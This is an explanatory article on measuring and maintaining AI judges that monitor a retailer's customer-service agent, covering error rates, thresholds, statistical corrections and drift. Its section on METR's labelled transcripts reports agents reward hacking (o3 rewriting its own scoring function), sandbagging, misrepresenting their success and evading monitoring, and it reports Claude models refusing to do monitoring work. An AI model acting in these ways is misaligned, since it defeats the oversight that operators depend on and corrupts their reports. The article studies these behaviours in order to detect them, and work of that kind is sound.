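Five other MagicSchool judges never became good enough to use. Each had to check whether a response followed a long list of instructions that varied from one conversation to the next, and even their best versions flagged 2.2% to 20.7% of the difficult requests. Rohlfs and colleagues now favour building a separate judge for each instruction that matters most. The retailer would likely have the same difficulty if it used one judge to enforce its whole policy manual.

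### What a unanimous panel does to both error rates

A panel of three runs would be remarkably effective if the runs were independent. The judge would wrongly flag a good conversation three times in a row with a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. It would flag a real failure three times in a row with a probability of 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the panel would miss 27.1% of failures instead of 10%. The retailer could also require a majority of the runs to agree, or review anything that a single run flags:

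| Rule, if runs were independent | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 |
| Any of three | 99.9% | 2.97% | 100 | 2,967 |
| At least two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% | 97 | 30 |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% | 73 | 0.1 |

This calculation overstates what a majority vote achieves at three times the price. In practice, the vote can't nearly eliminate both kinds of error, because the runs share the same model, rubric and evidence and differ only in the random choices the model makes as it writes. If the judge flags a good conversation because it was never shown the manager's approval, that approval will be missing on every run.

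MagicSchool's records show that, for three of its judges, the team first changed only the number of runs, from one to three, and kept the same rubrics. Flags fell by about 40% on average. If the runs had been independent, more than 99.9% of the flags would have disappeared.

A simple model of the retailer's judge gives a similar result. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5% of good conversations on every run, and another 1% on half of its runs. A single run then has a false-positive rate of 0.5% + (1% × 0.5) = 1%. Requiring three runs to agree lowers the rate to 0.5% + (1% × 0.5³) = 0.625%, and requiring five lowers it to 0.53%. More runs filter out the inconsistent false flags, but they can't take the rate below 0.5%, or about 500 false flags a day.

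The loss of sensitivity is smaller too. If the judge catches 85% of failures on every run and another 10% on half of its runs, a panel of three catches 86%. It would raise 86 true flags and 624 false ones, so precision would rise from 8.3% to 12%. The gain is modest, but the panel adds only about 2% to the number of runs if it stops as soon as one run passes the conversation, because only the 1,089 conversations that the first run flags need a second.

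The few extra failures that a panel misses are the ones the judge was unsure about, and those may be the subtle ones. MagicSchool keeps its split verdicts for this reason, and Rohlfs and colleagues say the approach would be wrong for a system that protects users directly. The retailer can remove the persistent false flags only by changing something that all the runs share. Rubric changes appear to have produced most of the improvement at MagicSchool, although the team never tested the three changes separately. The reading-level judge still uses a single run, yet its flags fell from 11.3% of the difficult requests to none.

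### An audit of METR's labelled transcripts

Judges of AI agents have the same problem. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested five models on transcripts of agents attempting software and research tasks. The transcripts come from MALT, a dataset that METR (2025) built because it had started using AI judges to check its own evaluations and had no ground truth to test the judges against. People reviewed the transcripts and labelled two main kinds of misbehaviour, *reward hacking* and *sandbagging*. Reward hacking means cheating to get a high score, as when OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that measured its performance so that it would always pass. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can. MALT also includes many transcripts confirmed to be harmless, for comparison.

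The models included GPT-5, which METR had tested earlier, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs, the strongest judges caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure may not carry over to real cases, because most of those transcripts came from models that were told to sabotage the task, and the instructions were then edited out of their reasoning.

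Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to do the work. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have persuaded them, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. In a study by Abbasi and colleagues, the Claude Sonnet 5.5 monitor refused 174 times on one benchmark, and the software flagged the step each time. Excluding the refusals lowered the monitor's false-positive rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. The retailer should record refusals as unresolved and count them separately, so that a more cautious monitor doesn't make the agent look worse.

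A 5% false-positive rate creates a lot of work at scale. According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, the audit raises 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Many reviewers would welcome that 40% precision, but with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% to 98% sensitivity, it requires a misbehaviour prevalence of roughly 3% to 4%. At the retailer's prevalence of 0.1%, even a judge with 98% sensitivity would raise 51 false alarms for each real catch instead of 1.5.

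Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but are very useful for measuring how common it is. The first conclusion is right if the goal is to catch everything, but too pessimistic for a company that wants to catch more than it does now. At a 5% false-positive rate, the retailer's analysts would need 170 hours to read the flags and would find 90 failures, compared with about five if they spent the same time reading conversations at random.

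False alarms also distort estimates of how common a failure is. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset and the rest from their use at Transluce, an AI research organisation. In about 2% of the sessions, or 170, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and severe attempts to evade monitoring were about as common. A judge with a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag more than 400 of the other sessions, so its raw count would be well over twice the true one. To measure prevalence, an operator therefore needs either a much lower false-positive rate or a way to correct the count.

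### Choosing a threshold

Kim and colleagues, whose benchmark covers citation checkers, say that the right balance between misses and false alarms depends on prevalence, the relative cost of the two errors, and how much people can review. Suppose the retailer's judge returns a score, and tests on labelled conversations give these results at four thresholds:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flags a day | Failures found | Analyst hours | Extra time per extra failure |
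|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 50% | 0.05% | 100 | 50 | 3 | – |
| Strict | 70% | 0.2% | 270 | 70 | 9 | 17 minutes |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 1,089 | 90 | 36 | 82 minutes |
| Loose | 97% | 5% | 5,092 | 97 | 170 | 19 hours |

The last column is the one to use for choosing a threshold, because the average time per failure doesn't show how long the additional failures take to find. Moving from the strict threshold to the medium one finds 20 more failures and adds 819 flags, which take 27 hours to read. At the loose threshold, analysts spend an average of one hour 45 minutes per failure, but the last seven take 19 hours each.

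If an analyst costs $40 an hour, the extra failures cost $11, $55 and $762 each to find. A missed failure that costs the retailer $100 on average, in lost money and complaints, would justify the medium threshold but not the loose one. The same comparison works for a single conversation, which is worth reading if:

chance of a failure × cost of missing it > cost of reading it

Two minutes of an analyst's time costs $1.33, so the retailer should read any conversation with more than a 1.3% chance of a $100 failure. If sending one customer's address to another costs $5,000, the threshold for that failure is 0.03%. Each type of failure therefore needs its own threshold, because a single one would waste time on minor refund errors or miss serious leaks of personal data.

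The retailer may not have 36 analyst hours a day. Two analysts can read 420 flags a day. If they use the medium threshold and read the flags in no particular order, they find about 35 failures. With the strict threshold, they read all 270 flags, find 70 failures, and have five hours left over. If the flags are sorted by score, the analysts can use those hours to continue into the next band and would find about 74 failures, so the number of analysts determines the effective threshold.

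These figures assume that analysts recognise every real failure they read, which becomes less likely as the queue fills with false alarms. The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. If the retailer's analysts recognised 95% of failures in the strict queue but 70% in the medium one, they would catch 67 failures with the strict threshold and 63 with the medium one, which requires four times as much reading. The retailer can measure how often its analysts recognise failures by slipping a few known ones into the queue.

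The false-positive rate is easy to track once the judge is running. When failures are rare, nearly all conversations are good, so if the judge flags 0.27% of conversations, its false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.27%. Sensitivity is much harder to track, so the two analysts should spend some of their five spare hours reviewing a random sample of the conversations below the threshold.

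## Estimating the true failure rate from the judge's verdicts

A threshold determines which conversations analysts read, but managers usually want to know how often the agent fails. The share of conversations that the judge flags doesn't measure this. For the retailer's serious failures, the judge flags 1.09% of conversations when the true rate is 0.1%.

Suppose another of the retailer's judges looks for a more common failure, which is leaving part of the customer's question unanswered. It flags 6% of conversations. In tests on labelled conversations, it had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97.

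### Working back from the flag rate

Let θ be the true failure rate. The judge's flags are made up of failures it catches and good conversations it wrongly flags:

flag rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

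true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the unanswered questions, the estimate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or 3.9%. If the specificity is 0.95 instead, the estimate drops to 0.01 / 0.75, or 1.3%. The drop is this large because a judge that wrongly flags 5% of good conversations would flag 5% of the traffic even if the agent never failed. Real failures would then explain only one of the six percentage points flagged, instead of three.

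Sensitivity matters much less than specificity. Lowering sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the estimate only from 3.9% to 4.5%. In general, a small error in specificity moves the estimate (1 − θ)/θ times as far as an equal error in sensitivity. This ratio is about 25 in this example and 999 for the retailer's serious failures. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ratio for a related method.

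If the retailer only wants to know whether the failure rate is below 5%, it can use the same formula to convert that limit into a flag rate, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes. The converted limit is 0.03 + (0.77 × 0.05) = 0.0685, or 6.85%. The judge's flag rate of 6% is below that, but the test also has to allow for uncertainty in the two error rates.

### The margin of error

That uncertainty is large. Suppose the specificity of 0.97 comes from 200 conversations labelled good, of which the judge passed 194. The 95% confidence interval for the specificity is then about 94.6% to 99.4%. The estimated failure rate is 0.9% at the low end of that interval and 6.8% at the high end.

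Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that combines all the sources of sampling error. If F is the flag rate, n the number of conversations the judge read, s its sensitivity and c its specificity, and people labelled g good conversations and b failures, then:

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/g + θ² × s(1 − s)/b] / (s + c − 1)²

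With 100,000 judged conversations, 200 labelled good ones and 100 labelled failures, the 95% margin of error is 3.0 percentage points. About 98% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity estimate, so judging another million conversations would barely narrow the interval, while labelling 2,200 good conversations instead of 200 would cut the margin to one point. Lee and colleagues also add an imaginary success and failure to each labelled count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. With that adjustment, the interval runs from 0.02% to 6.5%.

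They tested their interval in a simulation with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones. The judge caught 70% of bad answers and wrongly flagged 10% of good ones. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true failure rates, the interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals calculated from the raw verdicts almost never contained it, except at a few rates where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

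An interval can be honest and still be too wide to be useful. If the analysts had labelled 300 conversations at random and ignored the judge, their margin would have been 2.2 points instead of 3.0. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone, given the same number of labels and unlimited judged outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula gives these ranges:

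| Sensitivity and specificity | Failure rates at which the corrected judge is more precise |
|---|---|
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% to 99.9% |

A judge that is less than about 85% accurate never helps with the estimate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. None was accurate enough, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

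### Correcting the count with a random sample

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Analysts label a random sample of the traffic, and the retailer measures how far off the judge's count is:

estimate = judge's flag rate on all conversations + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample

A label is 1 for a failure and 0 for a good conversation, so each missed failure adds 1 to the sum and each false flag subtracts 1. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000, analysts find 45 failures and the judge flags 68. The average difference is (45 − 68) / 1,000, or −2.3 points, and the estimate is 6.0% − 2.3% = 3.7%.

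The judge's flag rate in a random sample is on average the same as in the whole traffic, so the two judge terms cancel on average, leaving the human-labeled failure rate. This holds however bad the judge is, although a bad judge makes the estimate noisier.

The same sum can be written as 4.5% + (6.0% − 6.8%), which is the human failure rate in the sample plus an adjustment for luck. The judge flagged more of the sample than of the traffic as a whole, so the sample probably contained more failures than usual. But about half of this judge's flags are false, so the full adjustment goes too far. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies it by a number λ:

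estimate = human failure rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate on all conversations − flag rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge's verdicts out of the estimate. The estimate's variance is smallest when λ is the covariance between the human's and the judge's labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels, reduced slightly because the number of judged conversations is limited. For this judge, that value is about 0.51, which gives an estimate of 4.5% − 0.4% = 4.1%.

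If the true rate is 3.9%, these are the expected margins with 1,000 random labels and 100,000 judged conversations:

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±1.20 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.50 |
| PPI | ±1.19 |
| PPI++ | ±0.94 |

Ordinary PPI is barely better than ignoring the judge, and Rogan–Gladen is worse. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI, and that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. They also simulated datasets of 2,000 outputs with about 20, 100 or 200 human labels. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

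Chen and colleagues then estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. Of the three correction methods, PPI++ gave the narrowest 90% intervals, at 0.27 to 0.30 wide. PPI gave 0.35 to 0.44 and Rogan–Gladen gave 0.76 to 0.96, which at its widest covers almost every possible answer. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals roughly 0.25 wide, so these judges were too weak for even PPI++ to improve on that width.

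### When the labels come from a different mix

One important advantage of Rogan–Gladen over PPI and PPI++ is that the test set doesn't need to have the same share of failures as production. The retailer may have tested the judge on 100 known failures and 100 good conversations. If the judge flags 80 of the failures and three of the good conversations, the average difference between human and judge is (100 − 83) / 200, or +8.5 points. PPI would add this to the 6% flag rate and report a failure rate of 14.5%, which is too high because half the test set is failures. PPI++ fails for the same reason. Rogan–Gladen still gives 3.9%, because it uses the failures only to estimate sensitivity and the good conversations only to estimate specificity.

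Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. They kept the true rate in the judged data at 50% and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased, while PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed. If the retailer knows each conversation's chance of being selected for labelling, it can weight the labels and still use PPI. It can't do that with failures that came from customer complaints.

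Even the Rogan–Gladen correction requires the judge's error rates to be the same in the labelled set and in production. If customers mostly complain about obvious failures, and the judge catches obvious failures more often, its sensitivity measured on those complaints will be too high.

### Rare failures

The corrections work much less well for the retailer's serious failures. With a flag rate of 1.089%, sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 99%, Rogan–Gladen correctly gives a failure rate of 0.1%. With a specificity of 98.9% and the other figures unchanged, it gives a negative rate. Measuring specificity precisely enough to estimate the failure rate to within 0.06 percentage points would take about 150,000 labelled good conversations. Analysts could get the same margin of error by counting the failures in 12,000 randomly chosen conversations.

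Sensitivity also takes a lot of work to measure. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 labelled failures are enough to measure a sensitivity of about 85% to within 8.5 points, but warns that finding them may be the main difficulty. To find 100 failures, the retailer's analysts would have to read about 100,000 random conversations. Failures that the judge missed are even harder to find, since only about one in 9,900 unflagged conversations contains one. At two minutes per conversation, finding each missed failure would take about 330 hours.

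A better plan is to sample flagged and unflagged conversations separately. In 100 hours, analysts could read 700 flagged conversations and 2,300 unflagged ones, and would typically find about 58 failures in the first group and none in the second. From the flagged sample, they would estimate roughly 70 to 110 failures among all the day's flags. By the rule of three, there could be up to about 130 more among the unflagged conversations. The total is therefore between about 70 and 240 a day, compared with 20 to 290 from a random sample of 3,000 that contains three failures. Using the judge's flags makes the estimate more precise, but the judge could still be catching as few as about 40% of failures.

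No correction can recover the true failure rate if the judge never flags anything. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their ordering agent's gate, which passed every conversation in a batch. Such a gate has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes 0/0, and only human labels can show how many failures there were. A gate that catches about a fifth of failures still leaves the estimate very uncertain. If it flagged 10% of conversations, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on its sensitivity and specificity.

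### Weak judges and borrowed labels

The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad outputs equally often. Because the formula divides by J, a weak judge magnifies every error. At a failure rate of 3.9%, a one-point error in specificity moves the estimate by about 1.2 points if J is 0.77, but by almost ten points if J is 0.1. PPI++ is less affected by a weak judge because λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate relies mainly on the human labels.

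Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when someone also reuses one set of labels to compare two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge, and two AI judges marked the answers. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

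| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw marks | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same labels for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the correction with shared labels made the error much larger. Its 95% interval ran from −49.3 to −19.4, which would have looked like strong evidence that Qwen was better. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate labels removed the false certainty, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from −63.5 to +52.8. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval also excluded the true value.

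Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals, before comparing corrected scores. In biology, these figures were a clear warning against sharing labels between the models. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet correcting with shared labels still showed Qwen ahead with high confidence when the models were practically equal. An interval that includes zero is therefore not enough to justify sharing labels.

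The retailer faces the same problem whenever it updates its agent. Suppose the new version writes longer replies, and the judge's specificity on them is 0.95 instead of 0.97. The true rate of unanswered questions stays at 3.9%, but the judge now flags 7.9% of conversations. With the old error rates, Rogan–Gladen would put the true rate at 6.4%, and the retailer might withdraw a harmless update. It would be much safer to base that decision on a few hundred new labels from the updated agent, preferably using PPI++.

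### The limit on saved labels

There is also a theoretical limit on how much a judge can help, even if the retailer does everything right. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider any method that combines a random sample of human labels with any number of yes-or-no verdicts and gives an unbiased estimate. They prove that the judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most:

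1 / (1 − ρ²)

ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts. The best possible method is PPI++ with the ideal λ. With it, for the judge of unanswered questions, ρ² is 0.39, so 1,000 labels give an estimate as precise as about 1,650 labels would without the judge. For the judge of serious failures, ρ² is only 0.07, so 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 1,080.

The paper's main theorem assumes that the judge is right at least half the time, but is wrong at least as often as the monitored model fails. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, and the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. The reason is easiest to see in ordinary PPI, which uses the labels to count the judge's mistakes instead of the model's failures. If the mistakes are as common as the failures, counting them takes just as many labels. Using the ideal λ reduces the number of labels needed, but by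 no more than half. When failures are rare, a judge comes close to that limit if it catches all of them and raises one false flag for each.

The limit still applies when agreement is high. The judge of serious failures agrees with the truth in 99.0% of conversations, but the agent succeeds in 99.9%, so the judge makes ten times as many mistakes as the agent. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with almost any level of agreement can be useless for estimating the failure rate. For example, a program that flags 0.1% of the retailer's conversations at random has exactly the right flag rate and agrees with the truth in 99.8% of them, but it saves no labels.

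In the paper's experiments on a knowledge test and a chatbot benchmark, the gain exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the gain, but it stayed below two when the judged model was stronger than the judge or only slightly weaker. The experiments used models from 2024, but the theorem applies to any judge that meets its assumption.

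A better judge can exceed the limit because that assumption doesn't hold for it. If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the model's mistakes, the cap rises to 2/ε, so a judge with a tenth as many mistakes could in principle make each label as useful as 20. A judge is most likely to be better than the model when checking is easier than doing the task. For example, a judge that can look up the refund record has an advantage over an agent that had to interpret a confusing request. The judge of unanswered questions is only slightly better than the agent, with 37 mistakes per 1,000 conversations compared with the agent's 39.

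The theorem also assumes random sampling from all traffic, so reading flagged and unflagged conversations at different rates can do better. But Dorner and colleagues found that adding PPI to stratified sampling rarely gained more than another factor of two when the judged model was at least as good as the judge.

Another way around the theorem is to accept a small bias. Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the labelled data. On two datasets, toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this lowered the mean squared error (which combines bias and variance) by up to about 9%. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and correcting each group separately lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best existing method. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. If the ranges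 are wrong, collecting more data doesn't remove the bias, so the method is less attractive for a company that can label thousands of outputs.

The limit applies only to measuring a rate, so a judge that saves hardly any labels can still be good at finding failures.

### What can be checked without labels

Without labels, the retailer has one equation and three unknowns: the failure rate, the judge's sensitivity and its specificity. A flag rate of 6% could mean that 6% of conversations are failures and the judge is perfect, or that there are no failures and the judge wrongly flags 6% of conversations.

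The retailer can still check whether the judge responds to the agent's behaviour at all. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) presents three checks for organisations such as a Norwegian public agency that must choose between language models but has no labelled safety test in Norwegian. In its system, SimpleAudit, one model plays a user who probes the model under test, and a judge rates the conversation. The study used eight Norwegian scenarios on safety and law.

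1. *Does the score respond to a known difference?* They compared ordinary models with copies whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. With reasonably capable judges and probing models, scores separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00.
2. *Does the score depend mainly on the model under test?* They tried many combinations of models in the three roles and measured how much of the variation each role explained, after allowing for the other two. The figures were 52% for the model under test, 28% for the probing model and 25% for the judge. (These shares overlap, so they don't add up to 100%.)
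3. *Does the score stay the same when the test is repeated?* For ordinary models, the average score from one run was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average on a scale of 0 to 100. With nine runs, the gap fell to 0.9.

The retailer could adapt the first check by deleting the refund policy from a test agent's instructions and confirming that the refund judge flags that agent more often. It could then swap in a different judge to see whether the flag rate depends more on the judge than on the agent, and rerun everything to see how much the results vary.

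A consistently biased judge can pass all of these checks, although they can expose a useless one. For example, a judge that consistently flags 5% of good conversations by mistake will still give stable scores, and those scores will still change when the agent gets worse. Gautam and colleagues therefore say that passing the checks doesn't prove that a score reflects safety in real use.

They also compared smaller judges with GPT-5, which shows where the judges disagree but not which is right. The smallest judge gave a mild rating or a pass to 44% of the cases GPT-5 rated serious. Two larger judges did so in about 10%, while GPT-5's ratings differed from its own earlier ones in 4%. An operator without labels could use this comparison to reject the smallest judge, but would still need people to read some of the conversations GPT-5 passed.

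## Keeping the judge reliable after launch

Any correction for a judge's errors stops working when those errors change, and they can change overnight. MagicSchool, the education company that cut its judges' false alarms, once saw its pass rate for factual accuracy fall from 97% to 11% in a day. The vendor of the judge's model had upgraded it, and the new version failed answers that the old one would have passed. According to Rohlfs and colleagues, the team had to take time to investigate before it could confirm that the upgrade, rather than a decline in its products' accuracy, had caused the drop.

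An 86-point drop is large enough to look suspicious. If the upgrade had lowered the pass rate only from 97% to 93%, the change would have looked like an ordinary decline in quality, and MagicSchool might have spent weeks trying to fix its products. An upgrade that made the judge more lenient would have been even harder to notice, because few people investigate a rise in the pass rate.

When MagicSchool rechecked its 140,000 flagged failures, a second AI judge didn't confirm 94% of them, but that judge may also be wrong. If just 2% of the roughly 131,600 unconfirmed failures were real, it dismissed about 2,600 real problems. People can check this by reading a random sample of the unconfirmed cases. If they read 300 and found no real failures, the rule of three would put the number of wrongly dismissed cases at no more than about 1,300. They should also sample the confirmed cases, since both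 judges may raise the same false alarm.

### Finding out what changed

When a score moves, the cause may be the judge, its rubric, the monitored model or the traffic. Suppose the retailer's refund judge normally flags 171 of the day's 10,000 refund conversations, or 1.7%. One Monday it flags 600, or 6%. The retailer can investigate in four steps:

1. *Rerun a fixed labelled set.* The conversations, evidence and labels are the same as at launch. If more verdicts differ than usual between runs, the judge or its rubric has changed. Running the set again with the old rubric shows which.
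2. *Rerun old outputs with the new judge.* The retailer takes all the refund conversations from an ordinary day, with the evidence the judge received at the time, and compares the new flag rate with the old one.
3. *Compare exact-check results.* Counts of duplicate or missing refunds don't depend on the judge. If they have moved too, the agent or its traffic has probably changed.
4. *Read a random sample.* If the agent had really become bad enough to explain 600 flags, 300 random refund conversations would contain about 17 bad refunds instead of two or three.

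| What changed | Fixed labelled set | Old conversations, rerun | Exact checks | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's model | Verdicts change | Flag rate moves | Steady | Failure rate steady |
| Rubric | Verdicts change, then change back with the old rubric | Flag rate moves | Steady | Steady, if readers keep the old definition of failure |
| Agent | Same verdicts | Same flag rate | Often move | Failure rate usually moves |
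| Traffic | Same verdicts | Same flag rate | Steady within each type of conversation | Steady within each type of conversation |

Several causes can act at once, and the second step shows how much each contributes. Suppose the new judge flags 5.4% of the old conversations:

change due to the judge or rubric = 5.4% − 1.7% = 3.7 points

change due to the agent or traffic = 6.0% − 5.4% = 0.6 points

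With 10,000 conversations on each day, the margin of error on the second figure is about 0.64 points, so the retailer has no good evidence that its agent has become worse.

The old conversations show only that the new judge differs from the old one. The labelled set can show whether the new judge is better, since it may have flagged bad refunds that the old one missed.

The table doesn't fit the case where an updated agent fails no more often than before but may write in a style that the judge often mistakes for failure. The judge's verdicts on the fixed set stay the same because those conversations are older. The exact checks and the random sample are also steady, and only the live flag rate rises. Analysts will find the cause quickly if they read some of the newly flagged conversations.

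### Routine upkeep

The retailer can avoid most surprises like MagicSchool's by *pinning* the judge, which means requesting a specific version instead of whichever one the vendor recommends. It should record the version, rubric and settings with every verdict. Vendors eventually withdraw old versions, so pinning mainly lets the retailer choose when to switch. Before switching, it can run both versions on the same traffic for two weeks and have people label a sample of the conversations on which the two versions disagree.

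The retailer should also insert a fixed set of known failures into the judge's queue at regular intervals, marked so that they don't count in the statistics. Because these cases go through the whole system, including the software that fetches the evidence and the queue that takes flags to analysts, they can reveal problems that testing the judge alone would miss, such as flags no longer reaching anyone.

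The set needs some difficult cases. MagicSchool's judges catch all 570 of its deliberately severe failures, so a miss after an upgrade would be a clear warning. But a judge could become much worse at spotting subtle failures and still score 100% on the severe ones. The retailer should also keep part of the set away from anyone who edits the rubric, so nobody tunes the judge to those cases.

To recognise a real change, the retailer needs to know how often the judge's verdict changes when it grades the same case again. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured this with AI referees that ruled on 378 player actions in a wargame. The dice rolls stayed the same, so only the referee's rulings could change the outcome. On a second run, 3% to 6% of outcomes changed when the referee adjusted a target set by the rulebook, compared with 14% to 16% when it chose the target freely. Epstein has not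 tested judges that grade with a rubric, but the result suggests that specific criteria make verdicts more repeatable. It doesn't show that they make verdicts more accurate.

Totals can hide changes in individual verdicts. In the same experiment, a panel of four AI referees changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight, because 24 changes went one way and 16 the other. The retailer should compare verdicts case by case. If its judge normally changes 3% of its verdicts between runs, seven or eight verdicts will change on a fixed set of 250 conversations. If 30 change after an upgrade, the judge is different, even if the total number of flags is the same.

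For live traffic, the retailer can set *control limits*, the values beyond which someone investigates. A common choice is three standard deviations either side of the average. The refund judge's daily flags average 171. If they varied only by chance, the standard deviation would be about 13 and the limits would be 132 and 210. Weekends and sales make real traffic more variable, so limits calculated from several weeks of actual counts are better. The lower limit matters too, because a sudden fall in flags may mean the judge has stopped receiving the policy.

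Tighter limits detect smaller changes but raise more false alarms. With limits at two standard deviations, a measure checked weekly has about a 91% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, compared with 13% for limits at three. The sequential tests used to detect changes in the agent can also detect changes in the judge.

### Netflix's weekly re-grade

Netflix has published one of the most detailed accounts of this kind of upkeep. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes AI judges that check short messages about why a member might like a film or show. During tests, the system wrote hundreds of thousands of these messages a week. If a judge rejects a message, another model uses the judge's reason to rewrite it, up to three times. Netflix drops the message if it still fails.

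Each week, people re-grade about 300 messages. The sample includes messages that passed at once, messages that passed after revision and messages that Netflix dropped, with extra weight on new titles. The method of selection stays the same from week to week, so that the results are comparable. At least three people grade each message, and the majority verdict counts as correct. Netflix then scores the judge and each person against that majority. The judge must meet this standard:

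judge's score ≥ average human score − 2 × standard deviation of the human scores

Netflix applies it separately to the share of bad messages rejected, the share of good ones passed, and the share of bad ones rejected for the right reason. Netflix also checks new titles on their own, because problems are likely to appear there first.

Suppose three people score 96%, 93% and 90%. Their average is 93% and the standard deviation is 3 points, so the judge needs at least 87%, which is two standard deviations below the average. In a harder week they might score 94%, 86% and 78%, which lowers the requirement to 70%. Adjusting the requirement this way avoids blaming the judge for cases that people also find difficult. But careless graders would lower it too, and a standard deviation based on three people is very imprecise. A company that copies the method should add a fixed minimum.

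A score below the standard triggers an automated revision of the rubric. A person must approve the new rubric before it takes effect, according to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), which summarizes an October 14 post on Netflix's technology blog. Netflix keeps the old rubric in case it needs to switch back.

The judge met the standard every week during a five-week test with tens of millions of members, so Netflix never had to use this procedure on live traffic. The test therefore doesn't show whether the alert would catch a real decline or whether revising the rubric would fix it. By reading the messages, reviewers repeatedly found problems that the scores didn't show. Some messages compared stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultures, and others met every essential criterion but were still confusing. When a problem recurs, Netflix's writing experts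 revise the guidelines that both the human graders and the judges follow.

Kong and colleagues also suggest that if the share of first drafts that pass falls and stays low, the problem is probably in the model that writes them, not the judge. This advice is risky because the judge decides which drafts pass. MagicSchool's pass rate collapsed when only the judge had changed.

Having three people re-grade 300 of the retailer's refund conversations each week would take 30 analyst hours. If half of the conversations came from the judge's flags, that half would include about 63 bad refunds, enough to track how many flags are false. The other 150 would have only about a one in nine chance of including a bad refund that the judge missed, so the retailer would still need to insert known failures.

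### When the agent reveals less

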